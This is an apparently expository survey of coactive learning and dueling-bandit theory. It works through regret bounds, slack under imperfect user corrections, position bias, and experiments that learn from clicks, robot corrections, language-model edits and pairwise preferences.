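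When R‖w⋆‖ = 1, the total gain over T rounds is at most 2√T, so users cannot improve on the perceptron's suggestions by an average of 0.1 per round for more than 400 rounds. Small gains imply small regret only under the assumption that users gain more when there is more to gain. For example, if each correction recovers at least half of the possible improvement, an average gain of 0.02 means an average regret of at most 0.04. This assumption can be false, but researchers can test it by comparing what users saw with what they returned.

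So the theorem is uninformative for some users and quite informative for others, as four cases show. All four use α = 0.5 and T = 10,000, and R‖w⋆‖ = 1 except where the three articles are used. When R‖w⋆‖ = 1, the learning term, 2R‖w⋆‖/(α√T), is 2/(0.5 × 100) = 0.04.

### A user who is right on average

Suppose the site's suggestion is 0.2 below the best option. The user returns the best option three times in four and otherwise returns something 0.2 worse than the suggestion. The expected gain is 0.75 × 0.2 − 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.1, half the possible improvement. The slack is −0.1 after a good correction and 0.3 after a bad one, so its expected value is zero. If the user does at least this well in every round, the bound on expected regret is just the learning term, 0.04, which falls to 0.004 after a million rounds.

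Shivaswamy and Joachims simulated users of this type, who sometimes returned one of five randomly generated options but still met the condition with α = 0.5 on average. Regret converged to zero, and after many rounds it was nearly the same as with deterministic users.

### A user who spoils the best option

Now suppose the user meets the condition exactly in nine rounds out of ten. In the tenth, the best option is on the screen and the user replaces it with one worth 0.2 less. Over 10,000 rounds, these 1,000 errors produce a total slack of 200, or an average of 0.02 per round. Divided by α, this adds 0.04 to the bound, bringing it to 0.08. After a million rounds, the learning term has shrunk to 0.004, but the slack still adds 0.04.

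More data therefore does not bring this bound below 0.04. The theorem only limits regret from above, so actual regret may still fall below 0.04. A different learner could do much better with the same user.

Suppose the site in the three-article example has learned the weights (0.6, 0.6) and presents article C, but the reader slips and picks A instead. The weights become (0.8, −0.2), so the site presents A. The reader corrects A to B and then B to C, which brings the weights back to (0.6, 0.6). Each slip adds 0.52 + 0.32 = 0.84 of regret over the next two rounds. If the reader slips once every ten rounds, the perceptron's average regret stays at 0.084. If the site had stopped updating once it reached (0.6, 0.6), the slips would have no effect and there would be no further regret, as long as the articles and the reader's tastes stayed the same.

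For the perceptron, average regret also has a lower bound. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality bounds the inner product of two vectors from below as well as above, so the sum of true gains cannot fall below −2R‖w⋆‖√T. Average regret therefore lies within one learning term of the average signed slack divided by α. For the user with a 10% error rate, average regret is between 0 and 0.08 after 10,000 rounds, and between 0.036 and 0.044 after a million.

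In a web-search simulation with noisy feedback, Shivaswamy and Joachims found that average regret leveled off above zero, and they described their theory as showing that regret converges to the average slack. Their theorem proves only the upper bound, but the two-sided argument, which requires signed slacks, supplies the lower bound (up to the factor 1/α). Under the 2012 definition, the average slack may be high only because good corrections were not allowed to offset bad ones.

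The perceptron is vulnerable here because it updates its weights only when the user corrects it. Its score for the best option can stay only slightly above the others through a thousand successful rounds, and one mistaken correction can then erase that lead. *Stable Coactive Learning via Perturbation* perturbs the rankings to address this general kind of instability.

### A user who never corrects

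Here every gain is zero, and the slack in each round is half the possible improvement. Dividing by α gives the full possible improvement, so the theorem bounds average regret by average regret itself plus 0.04. The weights stay at zero, so if the site breaks ties in favor of article A, the reader loses 0.52 in every round.

Shivaswamy and Joachims point out that a program can easily detect rounds without a correction and may discard them as feedback. Discarding them does not affect the perceptron, because its update in those rounds is zero anyway. It also does not show whether the user was satisfied or had given up on correcting the site.

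Many real users are probably somewhere in between and correct a suggestion only when it is bad enough to be worth the effort. Suppose a user ignores any shortfall of up to 0.1 and otherwise recovers at least half of it. An ignored round has a slack of at most 0.05, so the slack adds at most 0.1 to the bound, which becomes 0.14. Counting the corrections gives a stronger result. Only corrections lengthen the weight vector, so N corrections can gain at most 2√N in total. Each gains more than 0.05, so there can never be more than 1,600, however long the site runs. In all other rounds, the user loses at most 0.1.

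### A user who follows a different utility

Suppose the reader's true weights are (0.6, 0.8), but topical headlines are hard to resist, so the reader always clicks as if the weights were (1, 0). After at most one correction, the site presents A in every round, and the reader never replaces it.

This feedback is ideal under the weights (1, 0), so the slack is zero even at α = 1, and the bound on average regret falls to zero. Under the true weights, the reader passes up an improvement of 0.52 in every round. At α = 0.5, the slack is 0.26 and adds 0.52 to the bound, the full amount the reader loses per round.

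Both bounds are correct for the same clicks. If a company estimated the reader's weights from the clicks and then calculated the slack from those estimates, the slack would be zero. Zero slack therefore shows only that the feedback agrees with the weights used in the calculation. Calculating the slack relative to the reader's true weights requires evidence about those weights from outside the clicks, and with some kinds of bias, no amount of the same feedback can provide it.

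### Slack under convex losses

Positive and negative slacks can cancel in ordinary regret because the bound multiplies each by the same factor, 1/α. For example, a slack of 0.2 in one round and −0.2 in another together add zero to the bound.

With a convex loss, the multiplier can vary from round to round. Take a reader who doesn't mind a shortfall of up to 0.1 and then minds each further bit in proportion. The slope of this loss is 0 for small shortfalls and 1 for larger ones. A slack of 0.2 where the slope is 1 and a slack of −0.2 where the slope is 0 contribute 0.2 together. In their proof for convex losses with slopes of at most G, Shivaswamy and Joachims allow for the worst case by multiplying every positive slack by G and every negative slack by zero. This amounts to using the clipped slack, max(0, ξₜ). Rounds in which the user made things worse need a further allowance, and the slack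 term becomes

2G [max(0, ξ₁) + … + max(0, ξ_T)] / (αT).

With G = 1, the user who spoils the best option in a tenth of the rounds now adds 0.08 to the bound instead of 0.04. The user who is right on average still adds nothing, because the version for expected feedback averages over the user's possible responses before clipping. A surplus in one round can no longer offset an error in another, so the bound goes to zero only if the average clipped slack does.

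That proof requires clipping the slacks, but a simpler argument does not. If the slope of the loss is never more than G, the loss in any round exceeds its minimum by at most G times the utility shortfall. The average excess loss is then at most G times the average regret, so the plain perceptron's bound applies with its signed slacks. This argument gives only the 1/√T rate. For strongly convex losses, the log(T)/T bound of Shivaswamy and Joachims also includes the squares of the clipped slacks, so one error with a slack of 0.4 adds more to the bound than four errors with slacks of 0.1 each.

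## Experiments with clicks, corrections and edits

The slack stays small only if people's corrections usually achieve a reasonable share of the possible improvement over what they were shown. Researchers have tested whether this happens in web search, robotics and writing. Only a few of these experiments used feedback from real people, mostly in small numbers, and the rest simulated users with a program.

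### Sixteen students and a search engine

Shivaswamy and Joachims needed a rule to turn clicks into corrected rankings. Their rule takes every result a person clicked while working on one question, including clicks after rewording the query, and moves those results to the top of the first list shown. If that list was A, B, C, D and the person clicked B and D, the corrected ranking is B, D, A, C.

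They tried the rule on records from an earlier experiment in which 16 undergraduates used Google to answer the same 10 questions. A student typically made about two queries and two clicks per question. About a third of the students saw Google's normal results, a third saw the top two swapped, and the rest saw the top ten in reverse order. Five other students then judged how relevant each result was. The utility of a ranking was its discounted cumulative gain, which adds up the relevance of the top ten results and gives lower positions less weight. A result in second place counts 63% as much as one in first place, and a result in tenth place counts 29% as much.

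The corrected ranking was better than the original in about 60% of cases and worse in about 10%. In most of the other cases, the student had clicked only the top result or nothing, so the ranking stayed the same. Corrections were accurate in all three conditions.

Sixteen students with 10 questions each produce at most 160 cases, or roughly 96 improvements and 16 declines. Shivaswamy and Joachims report p < 0.0001 from a sign test, which treats the cases as independent. They are not quite independent, because they share students and questions, but even 16 improvements against 3 declines would give a p-value of about 0.004. The study is good evidence that clicks by students like these usually indicate a better ranking. It is much weaker evidence that clicks are equally reliable for good and bad rankings, since each condition had only about five students.

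The study also doesn't estimate α or the slack. Both depend on the size of each gain and on the best possible ranking, whereas the 60% and 10% are only the shares of cases in which utility rose or fell. The published distribution of gains is weighted well toward positive values, so utility did not fall on average here, but the same percentages would give an average loss of 0.01 if every improvement gained 0.1 and every decline lost 0.7. The relevance scores came from the judges, whose preferences may have differed from those of the students doing the searching. No program learned from these clicks, so the study tests an assumption of the theorem but does not measure regret.

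### Simulated searchers and moviegoers

Measuring regret requires knowing the true utility, so Shivaswamy and Joachims simulated the users in their 2015 experiments. For web search, they took a Yahoo dataset in which each page has a relevance label for a query, fitted a linear utility function to the labels, and treated that function as the true utility. For films, they used a million MovieLens ratings by 6,040 people. They built the films' features from the ratings of half these people. For each of the other 3,020, they fitted a linear utility to that person's ratings and used it to simulate that person's corrections. The learner was the preference perceptron, to which the coactive theorem applies.

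With idealized users, who always met the α-informative condition, regret approached zero, with most of the drop in the first tens or hundreds of rounds. Lowering α from 1 to 0.1 makes the theorem's bound ten times larger, but actual regret rose by much less, partly because simulated corrections often gained more than the required minimum. Updating in batches also raised regret by less than the bound allows.

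The noisy searcher looked at the top 10 results and moved the five with the highest labels to the top. No linear function fits the labels exactly, so some of these moves lowered the fitted utility. As a result, average regret plateaued, at a slightly higher level when the searcher looked at 25 results instead of 10. Shivaswamy and Joachims attribute this difference to errors in the labels: a user who looks at more results can give worse feedback, because results whose labels are too high get into the top five more often.

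The plateau, like the slack, depends on which utility is treated as the true one. The simulated searcher followed the labels, while regret was calculated from the fitted function, so some of the apparent errors were preferences that the features could not represent.

Shivaswamy and Joachims compared the perceptron with a dueling-bandit method on web search, giving the bandit method the best of 25 parameter settings in hindsight. The bandit method still needed about 28,000 rounds to reach a level of regret that the perceptron reached in fewer than 100. It changes its weights in a random direction and keeps the change if the user prefers the result. With many features, a random direction is usually almost at right angles to the useful one, whereas a corrected ranking supplies a useful direction immediately. The gap is therefore due at least as much to the richer feedback as to the better algorithm,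 and a service whose users only compare two options can't close it by switching to the perceptron.

With noisy feedback, the perceptron outperformed a ranking support vector machine over most of the run on both datasets. The support vector machine, a standard method, was periodically retrained on all past corrections. On web search, the perceptron took about 20 minutes and the support vector machine took 20 hours.

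### Position bias and the perturbed perceptron

The simulated searchers chose among the results they inspected by label alone. Real searchers also have position bias, a tendency to click a result because of where it is on the page. Eye-tracking showed that students using Google favored highly ranked links even when they had looked at more relevant ones further down. This bias is one source of the instability that Raman, Joachims, Shivaswamy and Schnabel address in *Stable Coactive Learning via Perturbation*.

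Clicks can damage a good ranking. For example, suppose either of two results, P and Q, could be ranked first, and P is better. When P is first, 10% of users click Q, and when Q is first, 30% click P. Everyone else clicks the top result, which leaves the order and the weights unchanged.

While P is first, only mistaken clicks cause updates, and every update favors Q. Q soon moves up, and then the more frequent clicks on P bring P back. If each click shifts the difference in scores by one, P never builds a lead. In the long run P is first three-quarters of the time, so stopping the learning at a random moment would have a one-in-four chance of leaving the worse order in place.

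Now suppose the site flips a coin each time to decide which result goes first. Over 1,000 rounds, P appears second about 500 times and gets 150 clicks there, while Q gets 50 clicks in second place. P leads by 100, give or take about 14. Position helps both results equally, so its effect cancels and the difference in quality remains.

With the coin flips, users see the worse order half the time instead of a quarter of the time. The flips become worthwhile once the site has learned enough to fix the order, or sooner if the features let it apply what it has learned to other queries.

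The coactive proof tolerates options that fall slightly short of the learner's top score, so it can accommodate perturbed rankings. If the perturbation gives up at most ε of that score on average, the learning term of the bound becomes

‖w⋆‖√(4R² + 2ε) / (α√T).

With R = 1 and ε = 0.5, this is only 12% larger than before. The slack now describes corrections of the perturbed ranking, which can improve it more. However, ε must stay bounded. In the example, P's lead in score keeps growing, so each swap loses more and more. The bound then stops falling to zero, which is correct because half the users still see the worse order. A site can keep ε small by swapping only results with similar scores.

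Raman and colleagues tested their perturbed algorithm, which has its own regret bound, on benchmarks and with users of a live search engine. It substantially outperformed the existing methods. Of the search experiments covered here, only this one had an algorithm with a coactive guarantee learn from real users.

An older idea is to randomize rankings slightly to get fairer clicks. *Minimally Invasive Randomization for Collecting Unbiased Preferences from Clickthrough Logs* (2006) treats the presentation of search results as part of data collection. *BubbleRank* (2018) builds on this work. It starts from an existing ranking and gradually swaps less attractive results with more attractive ones below them. Its regret bound is larger when the starting list is worse, and with high probability it never violates a safety limit on the number of wrongly ordered pairs. The evaluation used a large dataset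 of real clicks.

Later comparisons support randomizing for some methods but not all. *Unbiased Learning to Rank* (2020) varied position bias from minor to severe. One click-learning method, PDGD, remained stable throughout when it could randomize the rankings it displayed. With deterministic rankings, it did worse than a naive method that trains directly on clicks. Two other methods, which correct for the bias statistically, performed similarly with and without randomization. A site that can estimate its position bias well may therefore not need to randomize its rankings.

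Simulated clicks are still common in this field. *A Control Function Framework for Mitigating Position Bias in Learning to Rank* (2025) generated up to 253,000 clicks on the Yahoo data. As clicks accumulated, the performance of its correction method approached that of an ideal "oracle" method, and it was more robust to noisy clicks than competing methods. Because the clicks were simulated, these results show only how well the method handles the kinds of error built into the simulation.

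### People correcting robots

Correcting a robot takes more effort than clicking, so a correction is less likely to be an accident. In *Learning Preferences for Manipulation Tasks from Online Coactive Feedback*, Jain, Sharma, Joachims and Saxena had people teach two robots how to carry things, such as keeping a knife away from bystanders or eggs close to the table. People could choose a better movement from a ranked list on a screen. They could also push the Baxter robot's arm to a better position, or use a simulator to move a point on the PR2 robot's planned path.

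Seven undergraduates took part, five with Baxter on grocery-checkout tasks and two with PR2 on household chores. Each worked through ten tasks and gave feedback until satisfied. On average, they chose from the list three times and corrected a position twice per task, and each task on Baxter took 5.5 minutes. After about five corrections, they rated the robot's movements higher than those of a system trained on expert ratings.

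The evidence that the robots learned personal tastes is weaker. Baxter's five users rated the movements they had taught it 3.8 out of 5 on average, and those taught by the other users 3.6. Two of the five rated the others' movements higher than their own. Most of what the robot learned may have been preferences that everyone shares, such as keeping a bowl of water level.

In a larger test, experts rated 3,400 movements. Jain and colleagues scored each method by how highly the experts rated its first choice, with 1 the best possible score. The coactive perceptron averaged 0.89 on checkout tasks and 0.85 on household tasks, while hand-written rules scored 0.57 and 0.44. A method that treated every correction as the best possible movement scored 0.45 and 0.54, apparently because it accumulated contradictory examples. This supports treating a correction as better than the suggestion it replaces,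 without assuming it is the best possible movement.

The theorem covers the robots' linear scoring functions, except in one case. A robot can't search every possible movement, so it samples some and presents the one with the highest score. If the user chooses from those samples, the proof works as before, with the best sample as the benchmark. But if the user pushes the arm into a new position, the result may be a movement outside the sample that the robot would have scored higher than its own suggestion. The cross term is then positive, and the proof needs an upper bound on it.

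Schmittle, Choudhury and Srinivasa (2021), in *Learning Online from Corrective Feedback*, extended the approach to several kinds of feedback, including rough instructions such as "avoid doors". Their learner was again linear, but the teachers were programs. A small simulated car drove through three virtual houses, and each teacher corrected it only when its loss exceeded a threshold. In one house, every kind of feedback brought the loss close to zero within 5,000 steps. In the other two, the loss leveled off at around 20. They attribute this to the threshold being too high for the task, so that the teacher stopped correcting while there was still plenty to improve.

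Schmittle and colleagues adapt the α-informative condition to prove a general regret bound, under which average regret shrinks like 1/√T. For the preference perceptron, however, this bound gives total regret of order T, so it doesn't guarantee that average regret shrinks. They had to use the original coactive learning proof to recover the 1/√T rate.

### Language models and improved drafts

Tucker and colleagues applied coactive learning to language models in 2024. They considered it too expensive to collect corrections from people, so they used an "expert" language model as the user. In one version, the expert wrote five alternatives to each draft and returned the worst one that was still better than the draft. In another, it rewrote only the draft's last few words. The learner then trained on each pair of draft and correction with direct preference optimization, a method that makes a model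 more likely to produce the preferred text and less likely to produce the other.

The two main experiments used a model with 7 billion parameters for summarizing Reddit posts and one with 13 billion for answering requests. GPT-4 compared each trained model's answers with those of the original model, and the table shows how often GPT-4 chose the trained model's answer.

| Feedback used in training | Summaries | Answers to requests |
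|---|---|---|
| Improved drafts | 67.4% | 58.8% |
| Improved drafts, some of them worse than the original | 67.3% | 58.9% |
| Comparisons of the model's own drafts, without errors | 56.0% | 54.4% |

Corrections probably outperform comparisons partly because they contain new writing by a better model, whereas a comparison only ranks two of the learner's own drafts. Real editors would also supply new writing, but its quality would be uneven.

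The second row is weaker evidence of robustness than it appears, because the theorem counts the size of an error as well as its frequency. By the end of training, more than 35% of the "corrections" of summaries and more than 45% of those of answers were worse than the drafts. But when none of the five alternatives beat the draft, the simulated user returned the best of them, so its mistakes were about as small as they could be. In a further experiment with a smaller model, the error rate rose to about 40%, but the mistakes were again generally the best alternatives that fell short of the draft. The experiments show that these models tolerated many small errors, but not how they would cope with large ones or with an editor who always makes the text longer.

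The perceptron's bound does not cover these nonlinear models, and the more general theorem still needs a separate proof. That theorem assumes that the learner presents its highest-scoring text, but the two large experiments used a single random draft per prompt to save computation. In tests on the smaller model, choosing the best of three drafts clearly helped, and choosing from nine added little more.

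### Learning from edits

A writing assistant can also learn from edits without any retraining. In *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 write a short description of the user's taste, such as "bullet points, brief", after each substantial edit. For a new document, the system looked up descriptions from similar documents and added a summary of them to the prompt.

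GPT-4 also played the user, with a hidden preference for each type of document. The researchers counted how many tokens (words or pieces of words) this user had to edit across 200 rounds.

| | Summaries | Emails |
|---|---|---|
| No learning | 48,269 | 31,103 |
| Best version of the method | 32,974 | 8,391 |
| Told the hidden preference | 6,573 | 1,851 |

The method reduced editing by 31% for summaries and 73% for emails, closing about 37% and 78% of the gap to a system that knew the hidden preference. On summaries, two simpler methods that learned one preference for all documents needed more edits than no learning, because they applied preferences from one type of document to the others.

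The version with the fewest email edits had the least accurate preference descriptions of the four versions tested. Its descriptions matched the right type of document only 36% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. This language-model result resembles the case of a learner that makes good choices with the wrong weights.

People took part only in small checks of the summaries. Seven evaluators preferred the method's output to a rival's in 11 of 15 pairs. Three others edited a mixed set of summaries, and their edits averaged 211 tokens for the method's summaries and 98 for those written with the hidden preference. The researchers had told them which preference to edit to, so this was more a test of whether the simulated user's edits were realistic than of whether the system can learn what a person wants. The method has no regret theorem, and the experiments measure editing effort, which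 also falls to zero when a user gives up on editing.

Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026), in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, supply some of the missing theory. They consider three ways to use a log of edits: training a model to imitate the edited text, to prefer the edited text to the draft, or to write text that needs few edits. Their key assumption is that a user is more likely to edit draft A into B than B into A by the same factor that an ideal model is more likely to write B than A. They also assume that an edit has at least some probability γ of producing the ideal text, whatever the draft.

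Under these assumptions, editing shrinks the distance between the drafts and the ideal model's output by at least a fraction γ. If the drafts start at a distance of 0.5 and γ is 0.2, the edited texts are at most 0.4 away. A model that imitates them perfectly can still be 0.4 away, and logging more edits of the same kind won't reduce that distance. In theory, learning to prefer edits to drafts has no such limit, but it requires a log that covers the kinds of text the trained model might write.

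To test this, they trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on edits by another language model. A thorough editor fixed everything that violated its hidden preferences, and a light editor fixed only some of it. The table gives the average amount of editing needed, relative to the length of the draft, in 200 test rounds with the thorough editor.

| Training | Summaries, thorough editor | Summaries, light editor | Emails, thorough editor | Emails, light editor |
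|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Imitate the edits | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Prefer edits to drafts | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Both together | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Choose among the three trained models during testing | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

As the theory predicts, imitation worked much better with the thorough editor's summaries than with the light editor's. The theory does not explain why learning to prefer the thorough editor's summaries made the model worse than it was without training. The models trained on preferences tended to repeat themselves until they reached the length limit, and Misra and colleagues had to trim the repetition.

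The theorems assume that training can produce the ideal model and that it finds the best fit to the data. Nobody has verified either assumption for a network of this size. The last row has stronger theoretical support, because standard bandit theory covers a choice among three fixed models as long as the user's behavior stays the same. But the theory only guarantees performance close to that of the best of the three, which may be poor. Misra and colleagues leave tests with people to future work.

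*Actionable Feedback* (2026) studies edits of clinical documentation, and criticizes the experiments by Gao and colleagues for relying on simulated edits that are not based on how people really edit. Its findings also suggest that some clinicians' edits are unsuitable as training examples, although earlier clinical work assumed that all of them were suitable. A clinician might add something remembered from an earlier visit. This improves the note, but a model that never had that information can only learn from the edit to make up such details.

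## Comparisons with random errors

The only feedback many systems get is a person's choice between two options, such as two drafts of an email. The standard model of such feedback is the dueling bandit, which Di, He and Gu (2024), in *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits from Adversarial Feedback*, credit to a 2012 paper by Yue, Broder, Kleinberg and Joachims. In the basic theory, any single choice may be wrong, but the better option is always more likely to be chosen.

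### Two options, one answer

In round t the learner sees the context xₜ and shows two options, yₜ and zₜ. The user prefers yₜ with probability

σ(U(xₜ, yₜ) − U(xₜ, zₜ)).

The link function σ rises with the difference in utility and satisfies σ(v) + σ(−v) = 1, so two equally good options each win half the time. The Bradley–Terry model, the usual choice, uses the logistic curve σ(v) = 1/(1 + e^(−v)). Under this model, for the three articles in the earlier example, B beats A 55.0% of the time, C beats B 57.9% of the time and C beats A 62.7% of the time.

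This reader is quite erratic. If all the utilities were ten times as large, the ranking would be the same, but C would beat A 99.5% of the time.

The user has to look at both options, so dueling regret counts both:

Regret(T) = Σ [2U(xₜ, y⋆ₜ) − U(xₜ, yₜ) − U(xₜ, zₜ)], over t = 1, …, T.

Showing A and B costs 0.52 + 0.32 = 0.84. The only free choice in the example is to show C next to itself, and the answer to that teaches the site nothing, so the site pays for every useful comparison. (A more lenient version, weak regret, counts only the better of the two options. Showing C next to A would then be free.)

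### Why the learner has to explore

A dueling learner receives no corrections that introduce alternatives, so it has to try them itself. A site that only pairs A with B can eventually infer from the 55% win rate that B is worth 0.2 more than A, but not whether C is better. That difference is consistent with both the true weights (0.6, 0.8) and the weights (0, 0.2), under which B is the best article, at 0.2 against 0.16 for C. The site has to show C to find out, and doing so may add to its regret.

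Optimism is a common rule for deciding when to take that risk. The learner scores an uncertain option near the highest value consistent with the data. Showing the option adds little regret if it is as good as its score, and if it is worse, the answers lower its score until the learner stops showing it.

### An optimistic algorithm for linear utilities

Di and colleagues designed their algorithm to handle deliberately flipped answers too, but it becomes fairly simple when there are none. It assumes feature vectors of length at most 1 and true weights w⋆ of length at most W. The constant κ is the smallest slope of the link function over all utility differences that could occur. In each round, the learner does the following.

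1. **Estimate.** Find the weights wₜ that make the answers so far most likely, with a small penalty on long weight vectors. For the logistic link, this is ordinary logistic regression on the differences between feature vectors.
2. **Form a confidence set.** With Δₛ = φ(xₛ, yₛ) − φ(xₛ, zₛ) for each earlier round s, compute the matrix Vₜ = λI + κ Σ ΔₛΔₛᵀ, where I is the identity matrix and λ a small constant. The set contains every w for which (w − wₜ)ᵀVₜ(w − wₜ) ≤ β².
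3. **Choose the pair.** Show the y and z that maximize wₜ · [φ(xₜ, y) + φ(xₜ, z)] + β × width(y, z), where the width is √(ΔᵀVₜ⁻¹Δ) for Δ = φ(xₜ, y) − φ(xₜ, z).
4. **Update.** Record the answer and go on to the next round.

The confidence set is an ellipsoid around the estimate, thin in the directions that past comparisons have tested and long in the others. Multiplying the width by β gives the most that the utility difference between y and z can change if wₜ is replaced by any other weights in the set. The score in step 3 is therefore higher for pairs that look good and for pairs that the learner cannot yet judge.

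Suppose the news site has made 1,000 comparisons, all between A and B, with λ = 1 and κ = 0.1. The width of the pair (A, B) has fallen to 0.10, while (A, C) and (B, C) both still have a width of 0.43. B scores higher than A, so the site shows B and C next.

### Where d√T comes from

The proof bounds the error in the weights, then the regret in one round, then the sum over all rounds.

Each answer is 1 or 0, and its deviation from the probability of a 1 averages zero, so the deviations accumulate only as fast as a random walk in each of d directions. To turn an error in a probability into an error in utility, the learner has to divide by the slope of the link function, which is at least κ. Di and colleagues show that if β is of order √(d log(T)/κ), then with high probability the true weights stay in the confidence set in every round.

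**One round.** Swap the best option y⋆ₜ into the pair in place of yₜ, and then in place of zₜ. Neither new pair can score higher than the pair that the learner chose. Adding these two inequalities, and using the fact that no estimated utility difference is off by more than β times its width, gives

Regret in round t ≤ 2β × width(yₜ, zₜ).

So the learner can lose a lot in a round only when it is very unsure how the two options compare, and in such a round the answer is useful.

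With a single feature and differences of length 1, the width after n comparisons is about 1/√(κn). Since 1 + 1/√2 + … + 1/√T is about 2√T, the widths over all T rounds sum to about 2√(T/κ). If the rounds are split equally among d features, each feature gets T/d comparisons and the widths sum to roughly d × 2√(T/(dκ)) = 2√(dT/κ). The full proof reaches the same order, up to logarithms, for any sequence of pairs.

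Multiplying the sum of the widths by β gives √(dT/κ) × √(d/κ), so total regret is of order d√T/κ, again ignoring logarithms. Average regret per round falls as 1/√T.

Di and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can do better for link functions in general. When the link is a straight line of slope 1 around zero, every algorithm has a regret of at least d√T/40 for some user, which is 25 with ten features and 10,000 rounds. The hard cases are users with very weak preferences. Distinguishing a utility difference of ε from zero takes on the order of 1/ε² answers, so T rounds cannot reveal differences much below 1/√T. Losses of about that size over T rounds add up to about √T. Random errors in comparisons therefore rule out a guarantee that reliable corrections allow, which is that a learner's total regret stops growing when the number of features is fixed.

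That is a worst case, with a new user for every T. Regret grows far more slowly when there are a few unrelated options with clear differences between them. In Di and colleagues' table of results, the bound from *Versatile Dueling Bandits* is a sum of 1/gap over the inferior options, apart from logarithms and a term that depends on the number of options.

### A utility difference of 0.1

Take two options whose utilities differ by 0.1. With the logistic link, the better one wins 52.5% of the time. Suppose the learner asks n times and goes with the majority. Hoeffding's inequality states that the average of n independent answers falls short of its expected value by s or more with probability at most exp(−2ns²). A wrong majority requires a shortfall of 0.025, which has probability at most exp(−0.00125n), and this drops below 5% at about 2,400 comparisons. (The inequality is cautious. A normal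 approximation puts the number at about 1,100.)

| Utility difference | Better option wins | Comparisons needed by Hoeffding's bound | Win rate if bias takes away 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 2,400 | 47.5% |
| 0.2 (B over A) | 55.0% | 603 | just under 50% |
| 0.32 (C over B) | 57.9% | 238 | 52.9% |
| 0.52 (C over A) | 62.7% | 93 | 57.7% |

Finding the better of two options takes more comparisons and adds more regret when the difference between them is small. At a difference of 0.1, it takes 2,400 comparisons, and showing the worse option in each one adds 240 in regret. At a difference of 0.52, it takes 93 comparisons and adds 48. But a learner often doesn't need to find the better option when the difference is small. If the service will run for only 500 rounds, showing the worse option twice in every round at a difference of 0.1 would add 100 in regret, less than the 240 from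 finding the better one.

Now suppose the better option's chance of winning falls by 5 percentage points because of something unrelated to quality, such as its place on the screen. If its utility is higher by 0.1, it wins 47.5% of the time. After 2,400 answers, the majority is wrong with at least 95% probability, and more answers raise that probability toward 100%. A learner that fits the Bradley–Terry model would estimate that the better option is worse by 0.1. Near a tie, a 5-point bias is equivalent to about 0.2 of utility, so it reverses small differences, almost exactly cancels B's lead over A, and leaves C in first place.

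The d√T bound does not apply to this user. Its proof relies on the deviations having mean zero, so that their sum grows like √n. With a constant bias, the sum grows like n, so the true weights eventually fall outside the confidence set.

### When the answer is nearly certain

Answers with almost no errors cause a different problem than random errors do. The logistic curve is steepest at a tie and flattens out on both sides. Its slope at a difference v is σ(v)(1 − σ(v)), and the reciprocal of the slope is 2 + e^v + e^(−v).

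| Utility difference | Better option wins | Inverse slope |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 4 |
| 1 | 73.1% | 5.1 |
| 2 | 88.1% | 9.5 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 150 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 22,028 |

Where the curve is flat, a large change in utility barely changes how often each option wins. Suppose two good drafts, with utilities of 6 and 5, are each compared with a poor draft of utility 0. The better draft loses 2.5 times in a thousand and the other loses 6.7 times, so telling them apart this way takes a great many comparisons. If the two good drafts are compared directly, the better one wins 73% of the time. Estimating a utility difference near 5 to a given precision takes about 38 times as many answers as estimating one near zero.

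The bound d√T/κ contains the inverse of the smallest slope, which multiplies the bound by 150 if utilities can differ by 5, and by about 22,000 if they can differ by 10. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* that questions with one correct answer produce such lopsided preferences. They write that all earlier bounds for learning online from comparisons of language model responses grew exponentially with the range of utilities, and that some researchers suspected this was unavoidable.

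For some link functions, the dependence on the worst slope is unavoidable. The lower bound of Di and colleagues uses a link that is nearly flat even at a tie, where the answers are both random and uninformative. With the logistic link, the worst slope matters only early on, because a learner that has found good options mostly compares them with each other, and the curve is steep for those comparisons.

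### Getting rid of the slope factor

In a second algorithm, Di and colleagues exploit this for linear utilities. Instead of assuming the slope κ everywhere, the learner estimates the slope at each pair it has shown and gives that comparison a matching weight in its matrix. Without flipped answers, regret is of order

dW^1.5 √T + d²W²(1/κ² + W/κ),

up to logarithms. The slope factor has moved out of the term that grows like √T and into one that grows only logarithmically.

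*Saturation-Insensitive Dueling Bandits with General Function Approximation* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, September 2026) extended this to utilities that need not be linear. The learner starts with a class of candidate utility functions that contains the true one. It picks the candidate that best fits the past answers and shows the option with the highest utility under that candidate as yₜ. It then considers every candidate that fits almost as well, and looks for a second option that scores well under the best fit or that compares much better with yₜ under one of these other candidates than under the best fit.

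The exact weighting of these two considerations lets Zhang and colleagues bound each round's regret by errors about the pair shown. If e₁ is the best-fitting candidate's error about the utility difference between yₜ and zₜ, and e₂ is the error of the candidate that picked zₜ, regret is at most e₁ + 2e₂. When both errors are at most some small u, the two options together fall short of the best by at most 3u. They are then nearly tied, and the answer is informative because the curve is steep there. Rounds with larger errors can add a lot of regret, and their number may grow exponentially with the range of utilities, but it grows only logarithmically with T. For linear utilities, total regret is of order d√(WT) + d²W²/κ².

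The argument depends on counting both options in the regret. If only yₜ counted, a learner could pair an excellent yₜ with a terrible option in every round without increasing its regret, and would learn almost nothing from the answers.

The remaining term is large. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the original bound is about 1,500√T and the new one is about 16√T + 14 million when there are ten features and W = 2.5, so that utilities can differ by 5. The new bound is smaller only after about 90 million rounds. The algorithm may well do better than its bound before then, but it also requires heavy computation, since the theorem assumes an exact search over all candidate functions and options in every round.

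Chen and colleagues instead change what the learner tries to minimize. Many methods compare the current model's response with one from a fixed reference model. As the current model improves, it wins almost every time, and the comparisons stop being useful for improving it further. Chen and colleagues first bound preference regret, the shortfall in the probability of beating a given opponent. They then replace the opponent at intervals with the latest trained model. As long as the utility of the model's response exceeds that of the opponent's by at most 1, the shortfall in utility is at most the shortfall in win probability multiplied by 20 times the range of utilities. The number of comparisons needed to get within a given distance of the best policy then grows polynomially with the range. *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes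 a line of work that has since adopted preference regret to avoid the exponential factor.

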